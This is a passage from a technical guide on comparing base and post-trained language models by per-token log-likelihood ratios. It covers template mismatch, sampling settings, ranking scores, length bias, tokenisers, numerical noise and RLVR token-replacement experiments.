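Another problem with comparing against the base model is that base models have rarely seen the special tokens of a chat template. PyTorch's *Fine-Tuning Llama3 with Chat Data* warns that these tokens are untrained in Llama 3 Base. Hugging Face's *Llama 3 8B fixed special embedding* reports that in the 8B version, the weights are all zero for the tokens that mark the end of a turn and the start and end of a header. However, Llama 2's chat tags were ordinary text, and *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) found that some models had seen special tokens in pretraining, probably in code repositories and guides that mention them.

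Unfamiliar tokens distort the log-ratio in two places. In the prompt, they may keep the base model from predicting that an answer should follow, which lowers the probability it gives the answer and raises the log-ratio even if the answer is ordinary. The second place is the special token that ends the rollout. If its output weights in the base model are zero, its logit is zero in every context and doesn't rise when the answer is complete. This token's log-ratio is then mostly an artefact, so it is safer to leave it out or report it separately.

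Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, measured how much the format matters to two base models from the Qwen2.5-Math series. The numbers are average accuracies on five mathematics tests, in percent:

| Prompt format | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 33.1 | 38.2 |
| Qwen's chat template | 24.2 | 26.5 |
| Plain-text dialogue with reasoning instructions | 7.9 | 0.0 |
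| Four worked examples first | 19.7 | 23.8 |

They then trained the 1.5B model with reinforcement learning under the first three formats. With suitable training questions, all three runs reached about 40% accuracy. That was about 32 points above the base model's accuracy with the plain dialogue, but only about 7 points above its accuracy with the bare question. Most of the larger gain came from recovering an ability that the format had suppressed. These figures are accuracies, not likelihoods, but a base model that doesn't recognise the task will presumably also assign low probabilities to good answers.

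Scoring the base model twice reveals the size of the problem. Let $c$ be the prompt in the chat template and $d$ the same prompt as plain text. Then

$$\log \frac{P_{\text{post}}(y \mid c)}{P_{\text{base}}(y \mid c)} = \log \frac{P_{\text{post}}(y \mid c)}{P_{\text{base}}(y \mid d)} + \log \frac{P_{\text{base}}(y \mid d)}{P_{\text{base}}(y \mid c)}.$$

The last term involves only the base model, so training does not affect it. If a rollout scores 30 nats with the chat template and the last term is 20, two thirds of the apparent change comes from the format.

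The simplest remedy is to give the base model a plain-text dialogue, with labels such as "User:" and "Assistant:", while the post-trained model keeps its own template, so that both see the same conversation in different formats. This works for many base models, and Ettinger and colleagues found that simple prompts did much better than standard chat templates when they trained OLMo 3 Base with reinforcement learning. But no format suits every model. To choose one, Liu, Chen and colleagues gave each base model 500 mathematics questions and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether the model answered them or merely continued the text. Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often with the plain dialogue, whereas the Qwen2.5 models answered every time with no template.

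Another remedy is to put a few example exchanges before the prompt. The base model will then usually produce an answer, but the examples also demonstrate a style. Lin and colleagues used a system prompt and three fixed examples, whose answers affirm the question, list points in detail and close with an engaging summary. On their tests, some base models prompted this way matched or surpassed post-trained versions. If such a prompted model serves as the reference, the log-ratio will be near zero for much of the style that post-training added. This reference is useful for finding changes that prompting can't reproduce, but poorly suited to finding everything that changed.

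Using the SFT checkpoint as the reference removes most of the mismatch, since both models have trained on the template, but the comparison then leaves out whatever SFT did. For preference training, this is clearly the best choice. The template can change slightly between stages, so one should still compare the token sequences. *Many Biases, One Circuit* mentions that the DPO version of OLMo 2 32B adds a token at the beginning of the text.

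### Which model writes the rollouts

Rollouts from the post-trained model show what training added. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, used them to compare Qwen2.5-32B with versions trained by RLVR. The base model and the RLVR version both scored text written by the RLVR version. Comparing their scores at each token shows how the base model would have to change to write the same text.

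Rollouts from the post-trained model are poor at showing what training removed. Suppose the reference model insults the user in 2% of its answers, and training eliminates the insults without changing the relative frequencies of the other answers. Each of the other answers becomes $1/0.98$ times as likely, a log-ratio of 0.02 nats, so no rollout from the post-trained model would stand out. Among 1,000 rollouts from the reference model, about 20 would contain insults, all with very negative log-ratios.

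If the reference is a base model, many low scores come from outputs that don't answer the question. According to Lin and colleagues, base models often repeat the question, invent further questions or add background instead. The post-trained model would have answered and stopped, so it gives such text a low probability. Training did cause this difference, but these outputs can fill the bottom of the ranking and hide more interesting losses.

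Drawing half the rollouts from each model helps capture both outputs that post-training made more likely and outputs it made less likely. An output's probability in this mixture is at least half the higher of its probabilities under the two models. One should record which model generated each rollout, because the log-likelihood ratios must be averaged separately for each model's rollouts to estimate KL divergences.

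Human answers, benchmark solutions and a third model's outputs are not samples from either model. Their log-ratios measure how training changed the probability of text that the two models might never write, like the correct graph solutions in Razin and colleagues' experiment. The limits on how many rollouts can have extreme scores don't apply to such text, because they assume that one of the two models wrote it. Fixed text is right for some other questions. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* scored the same documents under every OLMo 2 checkpoint, with identical tokens and positions, to study what can be inferred from likelihoods about whether a model trained on them.

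In longer conversations, the experimenter also has to choose where the earlier turns come from. When the models in *Coopshift* played against copies of themselves, each checkpoint produced its own history, so a difference in cooperation could come from how the checkpoints responded to a given history or from differences between the histories. Liu and colleagues therefore ran further tests in which different checkpoints continued from the same histories. When a likelihood comparison uses rollouts from both models, giving them the same earlier turns serves the same purpose.

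### Temperature, truncation and greedy decoding

Most programs that generate text adjust the model's probabilities before sampling. A temperature $T$ raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to one, so values below 1 favour tokens that are already likely. Top-p truncation keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to $p$ and discards the rest. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token. With any of these settings, the rollouts come from a different distribution than the one used to score them, so their average log-ratio no longer estimates the KL divergence.

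The three-answer example makes this concrete, if each answer is a single token. The log-ratios of A, B and C are −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23 nats:

| Sampling from the post-trained model | A | B | C | Average log-ratio (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no truncation | 28% | 38% | 34% | 0.30 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 23% | 42% | 35% | 0.35 |
| Top-p of 0.7 | 0% | 52% | 48% | 0.71 |
| Greedy | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.23 |

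Only the first row gives the KL divergence. Truncation more than doubles the average here, because it removes the one answer that training made less likely. Greedy decoding never produces C, the answer whose probability grew by the largest factor.

The log-ratio of a given rollout doesn't depend on how it was sampled, so rollouts from any of these settings can still be ranked, but the settings affect which rollouts there are to rank. Lin and colleagues decoded greedily, so their results describe one path per prompt, built from the most likely token at each step. Liu and colleagues ran the cooperation games at temperature 0.7 with a top-p of 0.8, and allowed only the 20 most likely tokens at each step. Such settings are reasonable for studying what users will normally see, but temperature 1 without truncation is better for estimating KL divergence or looking for unusual outputs.

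One can also apply the sampling settings when computing the scores. *Sparse but Critical* cut off both models' distributions at the same top-p before comparing them. A token can then keep a nonzero probability under one model and have zero probability under the other, which makes the KL divergence infinite or undefined. The study used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each model's distribution with the average of the two and never exceeds $\log 2$, about 0.69 nats. Its main pattern, that RLVR left most next-token distributions nearly unchanged, also appeared with other cut-offs and with estimates of the full distributions.

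### Which prompts, and how many rollouts

Broad user prompts are the natural choice when nobody knows what post-training changed. Lin and colleagues took 1,000 varied instructions from nine existing datasets. *Sparse but Critical* focused on competition mathematics, with 32 responses to each problem. That suits a study of reasoning, but it shows little about how the same training affected advice or small talk.

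Targeted prompts bring up a suspected behaviour more often, so they need fewer rollouts. They can also expose a change that doesn't show in ordinary answers, like the assumption about the user's gender that Kempf and colleagues' main methods missed. A story prompt that requires a pronoun for the user would let that assumption show in the choice of pronoun. However, somebody has to suspect the behaviour before they can write a prompt for it. Neutral openings, such as a greeting or the first words of a sentence, leave the subject to the model. They can reveal changes in its tone or the topics it tends to choose, but they won't reveal a behaviour that depends on a particular request.

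The number of rollouts sets a limit on how rare a behaviour can be and still turn up. If it occurs with probability $p$ in each independent rollout, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ rollouts is

$$1 - (1-p)^n \approx 1 - e^{-np}.$$

If a behaviour occurs on average once in 10,000 rollouts, sampling 10,000 rollouts gives about a 63% chance of seeing it at least once, and sampling 30,000 gives about a 95% chance. A single example is rarely enough to recognise a pattern, and a 95% chance of seeing at least five requires about 92,000 rollouts. Amplifying the difference between the models during sampling can reduce this number.

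The relevant $p$ is the behaviour's rate in the model that generates the rollouts. If training raised a behaviour from once in 10,000 answers to once in 100, then 300 rollouts from the post-trained model give a 95% chance of seeing it, whereas the same chance would take 30,000 rollouts from the reference model.

The formula treats rollouts as independent draws from the whole range of prompts, and repeated sampling on a few prompts breaks this assumption. Suppose that 1% of prompts trigger a behaviour, and that the model then shows it half the time. Sampling one rollout on each of 1,000 random prompts has a 0.7% chance of missing the behaviour. Sampling 100 rollouts on each of ten random prompts produces the same number of rollouts, but there is a 90% chance that none of the ten prompts triggers the behaviour.

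## Scoring and ranking the rollouts

Running a prompt and its finished rollout through a model produces a row of logits at each position, which scores the *next* token. Using rows that are off by one position gives plausible but meaningless numbers. With a 20-token prompt and a 3-token rollout, the rows at positions 20, 21 and 22 score the rollout's three tokens, and the row at position 23 isn't needed.

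A token's log-probability is its own logit minus a term for the whole vocabulary:

$$\log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = z_{y_t} - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

Repeating this with the reference model and subtracting gives one log-ratio per token. If the reference model receives the prompt as plain text and the post-trained model receives it in a chat template, the prompts differ in token length, so one has to count positions from the start of the rollout. Saving the per-token log-ratios, not just their total, makes it possible to compute any ranking based on them later without running the models again.

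### Sum, mean and maximum

A ranking needs one number per rollout, and there are several reasonable ways to get it from the list. Take three rollouts:

| Rollout | Tokens | Per-token log-ratios (nats) | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 0.02 on every token | **8** | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| B | 40 | 0.15 on every token | 6 | **0.15** | 0.15 |
| C | 100 | 5 on one token, 0 on the others | 5 | 0.05 | **5** |

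Rollout A has the highest sum, B the highest mean and C the highest maximum, so someone who looks only at the top-ranked rollout would form a different idea of what training did depending on which score was used.

The sum of the per-token log-ratios is the log-ratio of the whole rollout. Training made A about 3,000 times as likely, B about 400 times and C about 150 times. The sum is the right score for estimating KL divergence and, by the Neyman-Pearson lemma, for judging which model wrote a text. It is less useful for deciding what to read, because A ranks first even though its 400 tokens are each only 2% more likely than before and none of them stands out.

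The mean per-token log-ratio measures how strongly training shifted a typical token. It suits changes that run through a whole rollout, such as a more formal tone, and allows comparisons between rollouts of different lengths. However, the mean is noisy for short rollouts. If per-token log-ratios vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, the standard deviation of the mean is 0.16 nats for 10 tokens and 0.016 nats for 1,000 tokens. Very short rollouts will therefore be overrepresented at both ends of the ranking, even if training affected them no more than the rest.

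The maximum is best for finding a single changed decision, like whether to refuse a request or which name to give. Such changes often look like C, where the reference model would rarely have picked one token, but both models may continue in much the same way once it is in the text. The mean hides this pattern. If C had 1,000 tokens, its mean would be 0.005, a quarter of A's. But the maximum also depends on length, because a longer rollout has more chances to contain an extreme token. That token is sometimes just an unusual line break.

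To find changes confined to a sentence or two, one can add up the log-ratios in every stretch of, say, 20 consecutive tokens and use the highest total as the rollout's score. A then scores 0.4, B scores 3 and C scores 5. When nobody knows what kind of change to expect, it makes sense to sort the rollouts by each of these scores and read the top of every list. This takes almost no compute compared with running the models.

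### Length

If the post-trained model generated the rollouts, the sum tends to grow with length, because the expected log-ratio of each additional token is a KL divergence, which can't be negative. Among rollouts from the reference model, the longest tend to have the lowest sums.

In *LaSeR*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to judge reasoning models' solutions without an answer key. They sampled 32 solutions to one competition problem from Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, a model trained by reinforcement learning, and compared their likelihoods under that model and Qwen2.5-7B-Base. In all 32, the running total of the log-ratio rose with the number of tokens, and longer solutions tended to end with higher totals. Wrong solutions to reasoning problems are usually longer than right ones, so the total is a poor guide to which solution is correct.

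This result comes from only one problem and one pair of models, but the mathematics predicts the same direction for any pair. The size of the total does not always increase in proportion to length, although Yang and colleagues say it does. In the experiment with the silent teacher, for example, the later tokens added very little.

People who use the log-ratio to train models met the same problem earlier. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, took a model already trained with DPO, sampled several answers to each prompt and scored them by implicit reward. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers became the preferred and rejected answers for another round of DPO. On average, the preferred answer was 1,031 characters longer than the rejected one, so the next round would have taught the model to write at greater length. They corrected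 the score by subtracting a penalty for length:

$$\beta \log \frac{P_{\text{post}}(y \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \alpha\,|y|,$$

where $|y|$ is the number of characters. A random search for the $\alpha$ that brought the average gap closest to zero gave 0.023, and the gap became −21 characters.

In *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) traced part of DPO's length bias to the sum over tokens in its loss. When the preferred answer is much longer than the rejected one, its extra terms can inflate the difference in reward. They considered dividing by length, but objected that averaging removes the variation among tokens. Their method instead randomly samples the same number of tokens from each answer and sums only the terms for those tokens.

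Drawing tokens at random may work well in training, where the draws average out over many updates, but it is of little use for ranking. The expected total of 40 randomly drawn tokens is 40 times the rollout's mean, so ranking by this total gives the same order on average as ranking by the mean, with extra noise. Drawing 40 of C's 100 tokens would miss its one important token 60% of the time.

The simple mean is still in use. *Limite 1B* (Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues, 2026) describes a small mathematics model whose DPO stage averages the per-token log-ratios so that the preference signal doesn't favour longer or shorter answers.

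A length penalty is often better than the mean for ranking. Each rollout's score is its summed log-ratio minus $\lambda$ times its number of tokens, where $\lambda$ is the average log-ratio per token over all the rollouts. The score measures how far the rollout's sum exceeds what its length would predict. In the example, the three rollouts have 19 nats over 540 tokens, so $\lambda$ is about 0.035. A's score falls from 8 to −6.1, B's is 4.6 and C's is 1.5. This is the same order as the mean gives, but the two can disagree because the penalty gives more weight to a moderate shift sustained over a long text. For example, a 400-token rollout with 0.10 nats on every token would score 25.9, far above B, although B has the higher mean.

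If preference training taught a model to write longer answers, any of these length corrections could hide that change. So it is better to compare the two models' answer lengths directly before correcting for length in the ranking.

### Improbable tokens

Text that neither model would write, like the correct graph solutions, can still have a large log-ratio. This is especially a problem when people score every token in the vocabulary as a possible next token.

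Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, did this. They asked models for a one-word answer and compared the probabilities of all possible first tokens. Sorting by the raw log-ratio brought up junk tokens that neither model would give as an answer. They therefore weighted the log-ratio by the token's average probability under the two models. With $p$ for the probability under the first model and $q$ for the second, their mixture-weighted log-ratio is

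$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)(\log q - \log p).$$

Three invented tokens show the effect:

| Token | $p$ | $q$ | Log-ratio (nats) | Mixture-weighted log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junk | 0.000000001 | 0.000001 | 6.91 | 0.0000035 |
| Uncommon word | 0.001 | 0.05 | 3.91 | 0.10 |
| Common word | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.20 |

The weighting reverses the order, putting the common word first because its change affects the most answers. This is useful for studying how a model's usual behaviour changed, but it is the wrong choice for finding rare, serious changes. A harmful answer whose probability rose from one in a million to one in a thousand would score only 0.0035.

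The formula also works poorly for whole rollouts, because multiplying by their tiny probabilities would mostly sort them by how short and predictable they are. If half the rollouts are sampled from each model, each text appears with probability $\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)$, so the sampling has already applied the weight. One can then rank the sampled rollouts by log-ratio alone. The explicit formula is more useful for single tokens, short answers, and categories such as "refuses" or "complies" whose total probability one can estimate.

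### The test with authority words

To choose among eight candidate scores, Christian and colleagues changed a model and checked which scores could detect the change. They picked ten words associated with authority, including "obedience", "duty" and "tradition". They then fine-tuned the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, to answer questions like "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" with one of those words. The training set had 360 question-and-answer pairs, which the model saw 50 times each. On nine questions held out from training, the new model always answered with one of the ten words.

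They then ranked the whole vocabulary by each score. When the test used the same chat template as the training, four scores put all ten words in the top ten: the mixture-weighted log-ratio, the log-ratio weighted by $q$ alone, a score based on the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and the log-ratio with every log-probability below −10 raised to −10. The raw log-ratio left at least one of the words out of the top ten. Without the matching template, the mixture-weighted and $q$-weighted scores tied for best. The paper's main text says the mixture-weighted score outperformed all the alternatives, but its appendix reports this tie.

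Christian and colleagues preferred the mixture weight because it is symmetric. Swapping the two models reverses the ranking and changes nothing else, which isn't true when the weight is only one model's probability. The difference matters for words that training made much less likely. If a word's probability falls from 0.3 to 0.001, its $q$-weighted score is only −0.006, because the new model almost never writes it, while its mixture-weighted score is −0.86. The authority test looked for words that had become more likely, so it couldn't show this advantage.

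The test was also easy. Fifty passes over one-word answers changed the model a lot, and the ten words became its usual answers, which is the kind of change a probability-weighted score is designed to detect. The test is good evidence that the raw log-ratio is a bad choice for ranking a whole vocabulary, but it doesn't show how well any of the scores would detect a subtle shift in long answers.

### "Freedom" and "Love"

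Christian and colleagues used the score to compare Meta's Llama models with Google's Gemma models. For the question about the greatest thing ever, they compared the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B (the first model) and Llama 3.2 3B (the second). Out of 85,517 tokens, "Freedom" had the highest score, 0.50. "Love" had the second lowest, −0.39, above only the Markdown symbol for bold text.

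They repeated this for all 21 pairings of the Llama 3 models from 1 to 70 billion parameters with the Gemma 2 models from 2 to 27 billion. In every pair, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love", and "Love" was one of the two lowest-scoring tokens. The gap between them grew with the size of the Gemma model and, with one exception, with the size of the Llama model. The 21 results aren't independent, because the pairs reuse the same three Gemma models, but the pattern clearly isn't limited to one small model.

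Neither model in these pairs was trained from the other, so the result is a difference between two families. Their pretraining data, architectures and post-training all differ, and the log-ratio can't show which of these caused the result. Other evidence in the paper points to pretraining. The researchers also compared the pretrained versions of the two small models on nouns about individual achievement, such as "success", and nouns about relationships, such as "friendship". For positive questions, Llama ranked the achievement nouns higher than Gemma did, and Gemma ranked the relationship nouns higher. This difference appeared both before and after instruction tuning.

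They mainly studied reward models, which developers usually build by further training a language model. Ten widely used reward models showed the same split, depending on whether they were built from Llama or Gemma. When the researchers trained reward models from both starting points on identical preference data, the gap narrowed early in training but did not close. More data reduced it, and in their experiments mitigating it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. This is another reason to be careful about reading log-ratios as evidence of human preferences. If RLHF made a model more likely to praise freedom, the cause could be the language model used to build the reward model, even if the people who judged the answers had no such preference.

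### Differential score and differential rank

Ranking text by how much its probability changed between two versions of a model predates most post-training research. Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2021) developed the method to study privacy in *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models*. They asked whether someone with access to a model before and after an update could recover the text that had been added, such as company emails used to fine-tune a public model or new messages used to retrain a phone keyboard.

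For models $M$ before the update and $M'$ after it, the *differential score* of a sequence is the sum of the changes in its token probabilities:

$$\mathrm{DS}(t_1 \dots t_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[M'(t_i \mid t_{<i}) - M(t_i \mid t_{<i})\right].$$

The differential score uses no logarithm, so each token adds at most 1 and a five-token phrase scores at most 5. The relative differential score divides each change by the old probability. Each token then contributes its probability ratio minus 1, which is close to the log-ratio when the change is small and far larger when the change is big. The three tokens in the table above have differences of 0.000001, 0.049 and 0.2, and relative differences of 999, 49 and 0.67. The plain score therefore favours common words, as mixture weighting does, while the relative score gives improbable words even more weight than the log-ratio does. Even so, Zanella-Béguelin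 and colleagues found the relative version more robust to the random differences between separately trained models.

The *differential rank* of a sequence is the number of sequences of the same length with a higher score, so the most exposed sequence has rank 0. Computing it exactly would require scoring every possible sequence, and with a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are $10^{20}$ five-word phrases. They approximated it with beam search, which scores all single tokens, keeps the best, extends each of these by every word in the vocabulary, keeps the best of the longer sequences, and repeats until the sequences are long enough. The search can miss high-scoring sequences, so the estimated rank may be too low. The search also tends to drop phrases that begin with ordinary words or contain words like "the", whose probabilities the update barely changes.

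The first experiments used planted phrases, called canaries, such as "NASA used deadly carbon devices". The researchers trained one model on a body of text and another on the same text with copies of the canary added. For most combinations of phrase and number of copies, the canary was the highest-scoring sequence the search found. Rare words made a phrase much easier to recover. With one canary token per million tokens of Reddit comments, a phrase of only rare words scored 2.83 in a recurrent network, while a phrase of mixed common and rare words scored 0.23.

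They then added real messages from internet newsgroups to the Reddit comments. After an update with messages about ice hockey, the top phrases included "National Hockey League champions" and "Minnesota North Stars playoff". After an update with messages about Middle Eastern politics, a search starting from the word "Turkey" ranked "Turkey searched an American plane" second. This phrase appeared six times in the added messages and never in the Reddit comments. The same search on the updated model alone didn't find it in the top 10,000 results, so most of the information came from the comparison with the earlier version.

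They point out that deleting someone's data can therefore expose it. If a company removes a user's messages and retrains its model, anyone who kept the old version can compare the two to search for the deleted messages.

These experiments used models that were tiny by present standards and phrases of four or five words, so the results don't show how well the search would work on long answers from a modern chat model. In the experiments, a text could rank high because it was in the training data. When a fine-tuned model is compared with its base model, a top-ranked passage might therefore reflect a memorised example rather than a general change in behaviour. If the fine-tuning data is public, searching it can settle which is the case.

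Later training can also hide such traces. When the researchers continued training a model on public text plus a canary of mixed word frequencies, the canary scored 3.27. After a further round of training on other public text, its score fell to 0.26. This is another reason to compare checkpoints from immediately before and after the stage under study.

### Different tokenisers

Per-token subtraction only makes sense if both models split the text into the same tokens. Two versions of one model normally do, apart from special tokens added in post-training, but models from different families usually produce token lists of different lengths.

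Christian and colleagues handled this by scoring only tokens that exist in both vocabularies, which left 82 of the 162 nouns in their word list. Some problems remain because the shared tokens include fragments such as "Lib" and "Wis", which were both among the 15 tokens that most favoured Llama. If one model writes "Liberty" as a single token and another begins it with "Lib", the fragment gets a high score even when both models answer "Liberty" equally often.

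When the two models use different tokenisers, one can still compare whole rollouts by summing each model's log-probabilities over its own tokens. Each sum slightly underestimates the text's log-probability, because it covers only one way of splitting the text into tokens and there are often others. An average has to be per character or per byte, since the models split the same text into different numbers of tokens. A maximum over tokens has no clear meaning when the tokens differ.

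A milder form of the problem can occur with a single tokeniser. Models sometimes write a word in pieces that the tokeniser would have joined. If a program saves only the text and tokenises it again later, it may score tokens that the model never sampled. Prignano and colleagues had to retokenise some of their rollouts because they hadn't saved the original token sequences, and they marked the resulting benchmark scores as estimates. Saving the token IDs along with the text avoids this.

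### Numerical noise

Two programs that run identical weights on identical tokens can return different log-probabilities. Computers round numbers after most operations, so the result of a long addition depends on the order of the terms. According to *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (2025), programs for generating text and programs for training add up the terms of the attention computation in different orders, may store intermediate results at different precision, and combine operations in different ways, which changes where the rounding happens. With the 16-bit number format BF16, for example, one program may round the result of one operation before passing it to a second, while another keeps that result in 32 bits and rounds only at the end (*Where Rounding Happens Matters*, 2026).

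*Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* models all of this as a small error on each logit. If no error exceeds $\epsilon$, a token's log-probability can be wrong by at most $2\epsilon$, because its own logit and the log of the sum over the vocabulary can each shift by $\epsilon$. For small errors, the limit is about $2(1-P)\epsilon$, where $P$ is the token's probability. With $\epsilon = 0.026$, a token of probability 0.99 can be off by about 0.0005 nats and one of probability 0.1 by about 0.047. The noise is therefore concentrated on tokens the model was unsure about, which are often the ones that matter in a comparison.

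That value of $\epsilon$ is a realistic typical error. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) ran TinyLlama-1.1B, a small open model, in BF16 and in FP16, another 16-bit format, and found a difference of about 0.026 per logit on the first generated token. The most likely token was the same in all 100 tests because it led the runner-up by 0.70 on average. So identical output text doesn't prove that the log-probabilities agree.

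*Relax* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning software, measured how much the log-probabilities from a generation program and a training program differed on Qwen3-4B. The absolute difference was 0.0122 in BF16 and 0.0016 in FP16, which has 10 fraction bits compared with BF16's 7. Rollout A had a log-ratio of only 0.02 per token. If each of its 400 tokens had an error of 0.0122 nats with a random sign, the errors would mostly cancel, and their sum would have a standard deviation of about 0.24 nats. If the errors all had the same sign, they would add up to 4.9 nats, more than half of A's score. B's mean and C's maximum are much larger than the noise in either case.

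*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) sampled 32 responses per question at temperature 1 without truncation, then scored them again with the same weights in a training program. In BF16, the mismatch between the two sets of scores grew with response length, and switching to FP16 made it about 24 times smaller.

The best precaution is to score both models with the same program, precision and settings. Reusing the log-probabilities that the generation program returned for the post-trained model, and computing only the reference model's separately, adds the difference between the two programs to every log-ratio. Where memory allows, 32-bit arithmetic reduces the rounding error further.

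One can measure the remaining noise by running the whole procedure on a few hundred rollouts of different lengths, with the post-trained model in both roles. Every log-ratio should be zero. If the two scoring runs use different batch sizes, the order of the additions may change, and the spread of the results shows how large a log-ratio can be when the models are identical. It is best to compute this spread separately for the sum, the mean and the maximum, and for short and long rollouts, because noise affects them differently. Log-ratios between the pre- and post-trained models that fall within this range aren't evidence of a change.

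The same check catches some programming errors. If the code formats the prompt differently for the two roles, the first few tokens of the rollout will often have large log-ratios. If it reads the logits from the wrong position for one role only, nearly all the tokens will. But a mistake that affects both roles equally, such as using the wrong chat template, cancels out and gives log-ratios of exactly zero. Comparing the scores with the log-probabilities that the generation program recorded when it sampled the rollouts at temperature 1 can catch this kind of mistake. The two should agree to within the rounding noise. A larger gap means that the model is being scored on different input from what it was given when it generated the rollout.

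## Finding the tokens responsible and testing whether they matter

A rollout near the top of the ranking may contain several hundred tokens, and training may have affected only a few of them. To find these, one can colour every token by its log-ratio and read the strongly coloured ones in context.

A token with a high log-ratio may change the course of the answer or have no effect on it. To find out which, one has to change the token and see what happens to the text after it.

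### Measures with and without a direction

Suppose two models give these probabilities for the next token at one position:

| Next token | Reference model | Post-trained model | Log-ratio (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "So" | 0.7 | 0.1 | −1.95 |
| "But" | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| "Wait" | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.95 |

The log-ratio depends on which token the rollout contains: it is positive for "Wait" and negative for "So".

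Other common measures compare the models' probabilities over the whole vocabulary at a position and don't show which model favors the sampled token. In this example, the KL divergence is 1.17 nats in either direction and the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.25, whether the rollout continues with "So", "But" or "Wait". A divergence is therefore better than the log-ratio for finding every position where the models disagree, including those where the sampled token has a log-ratio of zero, as "But" does here.

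Entropy, $-\sum_v P(v)\log P(v)$, measures how uncertain a single model is about the next token. It doesn't measure the change between two models; both models in the table have an entropy of 0.80 nats, although they favour different words. Researchers still use it because RLVR seems to change mainly the positions where the base model was uncertain.

*On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (Huang, Meng et al., 2026) compares these measures on three pairs of base and RLVR models. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B (ORZ) and DAPO-Qwen-32B were both trained from Qwen2.5-32B, and UniReason-14B was trained from Qwen3-14B-Base. Each model wrote 32 responses to each of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students. Most tokens scored close to zero on every measure. The histograms of entropy and KL divergence looked nearly the same for text from the base models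 and text from the RLVR models, but the histogram of the log-ratio had a positive tail from the RLVR models' text and a negative tail from the base models' text.

We would expect roughly these two tails from any two different models, given the signs of the average log-ratios, so the tails don't show that the tokens in the positive tail improve the reasoning.

### How few positions change

*Sparse but Critical*, the same team's earlier comparison of Qwen2.5-32B with its RLVR versions, tested two training recipes on AIME 2024. DAPO has no KL penalty and allows a token's probability to rise further in one update than the standard algorithm. SimpleRL is more restrictive. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the base and trained models was close to zero at more than 83% of positions with DAPO and more than 98% with SimpleRL. The DAPO figure is more surprising because nothing in DAPO's objective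 explicitly kept the model close to the base model.

On average, the changes were largest at the start of a response and rose again slightly near the end. The researchers connect the early changes with the choice of approach, and the late ones with the format of the answer and where the response ends. Individual responses varied a lot, and isolated peaks could appear anywhere.

Searching for a list of typical words wouldn't pick out these positions. "The" was among the most frequent tokens where the models disagreed, but they agreed at the vast majority of its occurrences. Searching only where the base model was uncertain would miss some changes, because DAPO sometimes changed predictions the base model was confident in.

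Supervised fine-tuning changed far more than reinforcement learning did. The researchers trained the same base model on 42,000 examples distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and the divergence rose throughout the response. This fits the view that reinforcement learning makes only small changes to a model, but the two runs differed in data as well as method, since reinforcement learning used the model's own rollouts rather than another model's outputs. Fine-tuning the base model on its own correct solutions would help separate the effect of the data from that of the method.

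Even where the RLVR models had clearly changed (a divergence above 0.1), their most likely token was usually one that was already plausible under the base model. It was among the base model's top three at over 80% of these positions with DAPO and over 90% with SimpleRL, similar to Lin and colleagues' rank counts for chat models. DAPO's most likely token had a base probability below 0.01 at only about 5% of these positions, and SimpleRL's almost never did.

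### Replacing the tokens

To test whether the changed tokens matter, one can let the base model write the answer and replace some of its tokens with the RLVR model's choices. The procedure in Huang and colleagues' paper works like this:

1. The base model samples the next token, given the text so far.
2. The program computes a measure for this token or position and compares it with a threshold.
3. If the measure passes the threshold, the program discards the token and samples one from the RLVR model, given the same text.
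4. The program adds the resulting token to the text and returns to the first step, until the answer ends.

With the log-ratio, the program replaces a token if its score is below a negative threshold such as −0.5, meaning that training made the base model's choice less likely. With entropy or KL divergence, it replaces a token if the value is above a threshold. The thresholds can be adjusted to compare the measures at equal numbers of replacements.

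The log-ratio needed the fewest replacements to bring the base models close to the accuracy of the RLVR models:

| RLVR model | Its own accuracy | Tokens replaced in the base model's text | Resulting accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 52.6% | 8.8% | 52.0% |
| ORZ-32B | 46.2% | 10.8% | 46.2% |
| UniReason-14B | 54.6% | 5.4% | 53.7% |

Selecting tokens by KL divergence required more replacements, and selecting them by entropy required even more, up to about 30% of tokens. Replacing tokens at random raised accuracy much more slowly, so the location of the replacements clearly matters. The exact percentages are less certain, because results fluctuate with 30 problems. For ORZ, replacing 12.7% of the tokens gave an accuracy of only 42.8%.

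Part of the log-ratio's lead over divergence arises because a divergence rule makes some replacements that leave the token unchanged. In the example with "So" and "Wait", the log-ratio rule replaces the token only when the base model writes "So", which happens 70% of the time. A divergence rule replaces it every time, even when the base model has written "Wait". *Sparse but Critical* used a divergence rule and counted how many replacements changed the token. With SimpleRL on AIME 2024, there were an average of 75 replacements per response, but only 38 changed the token. The log-ratio is therefore an efficient way to choose tokens for replacement, but its lead doesn't prove that the direction of a change has more to do with reasoning than its size.

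The same paper also ran the experiment in reverse, with the RLVR model writing the answer and the base model supplying tokens where the two diverged. The percentages and counts here include only replacements that changed the token:

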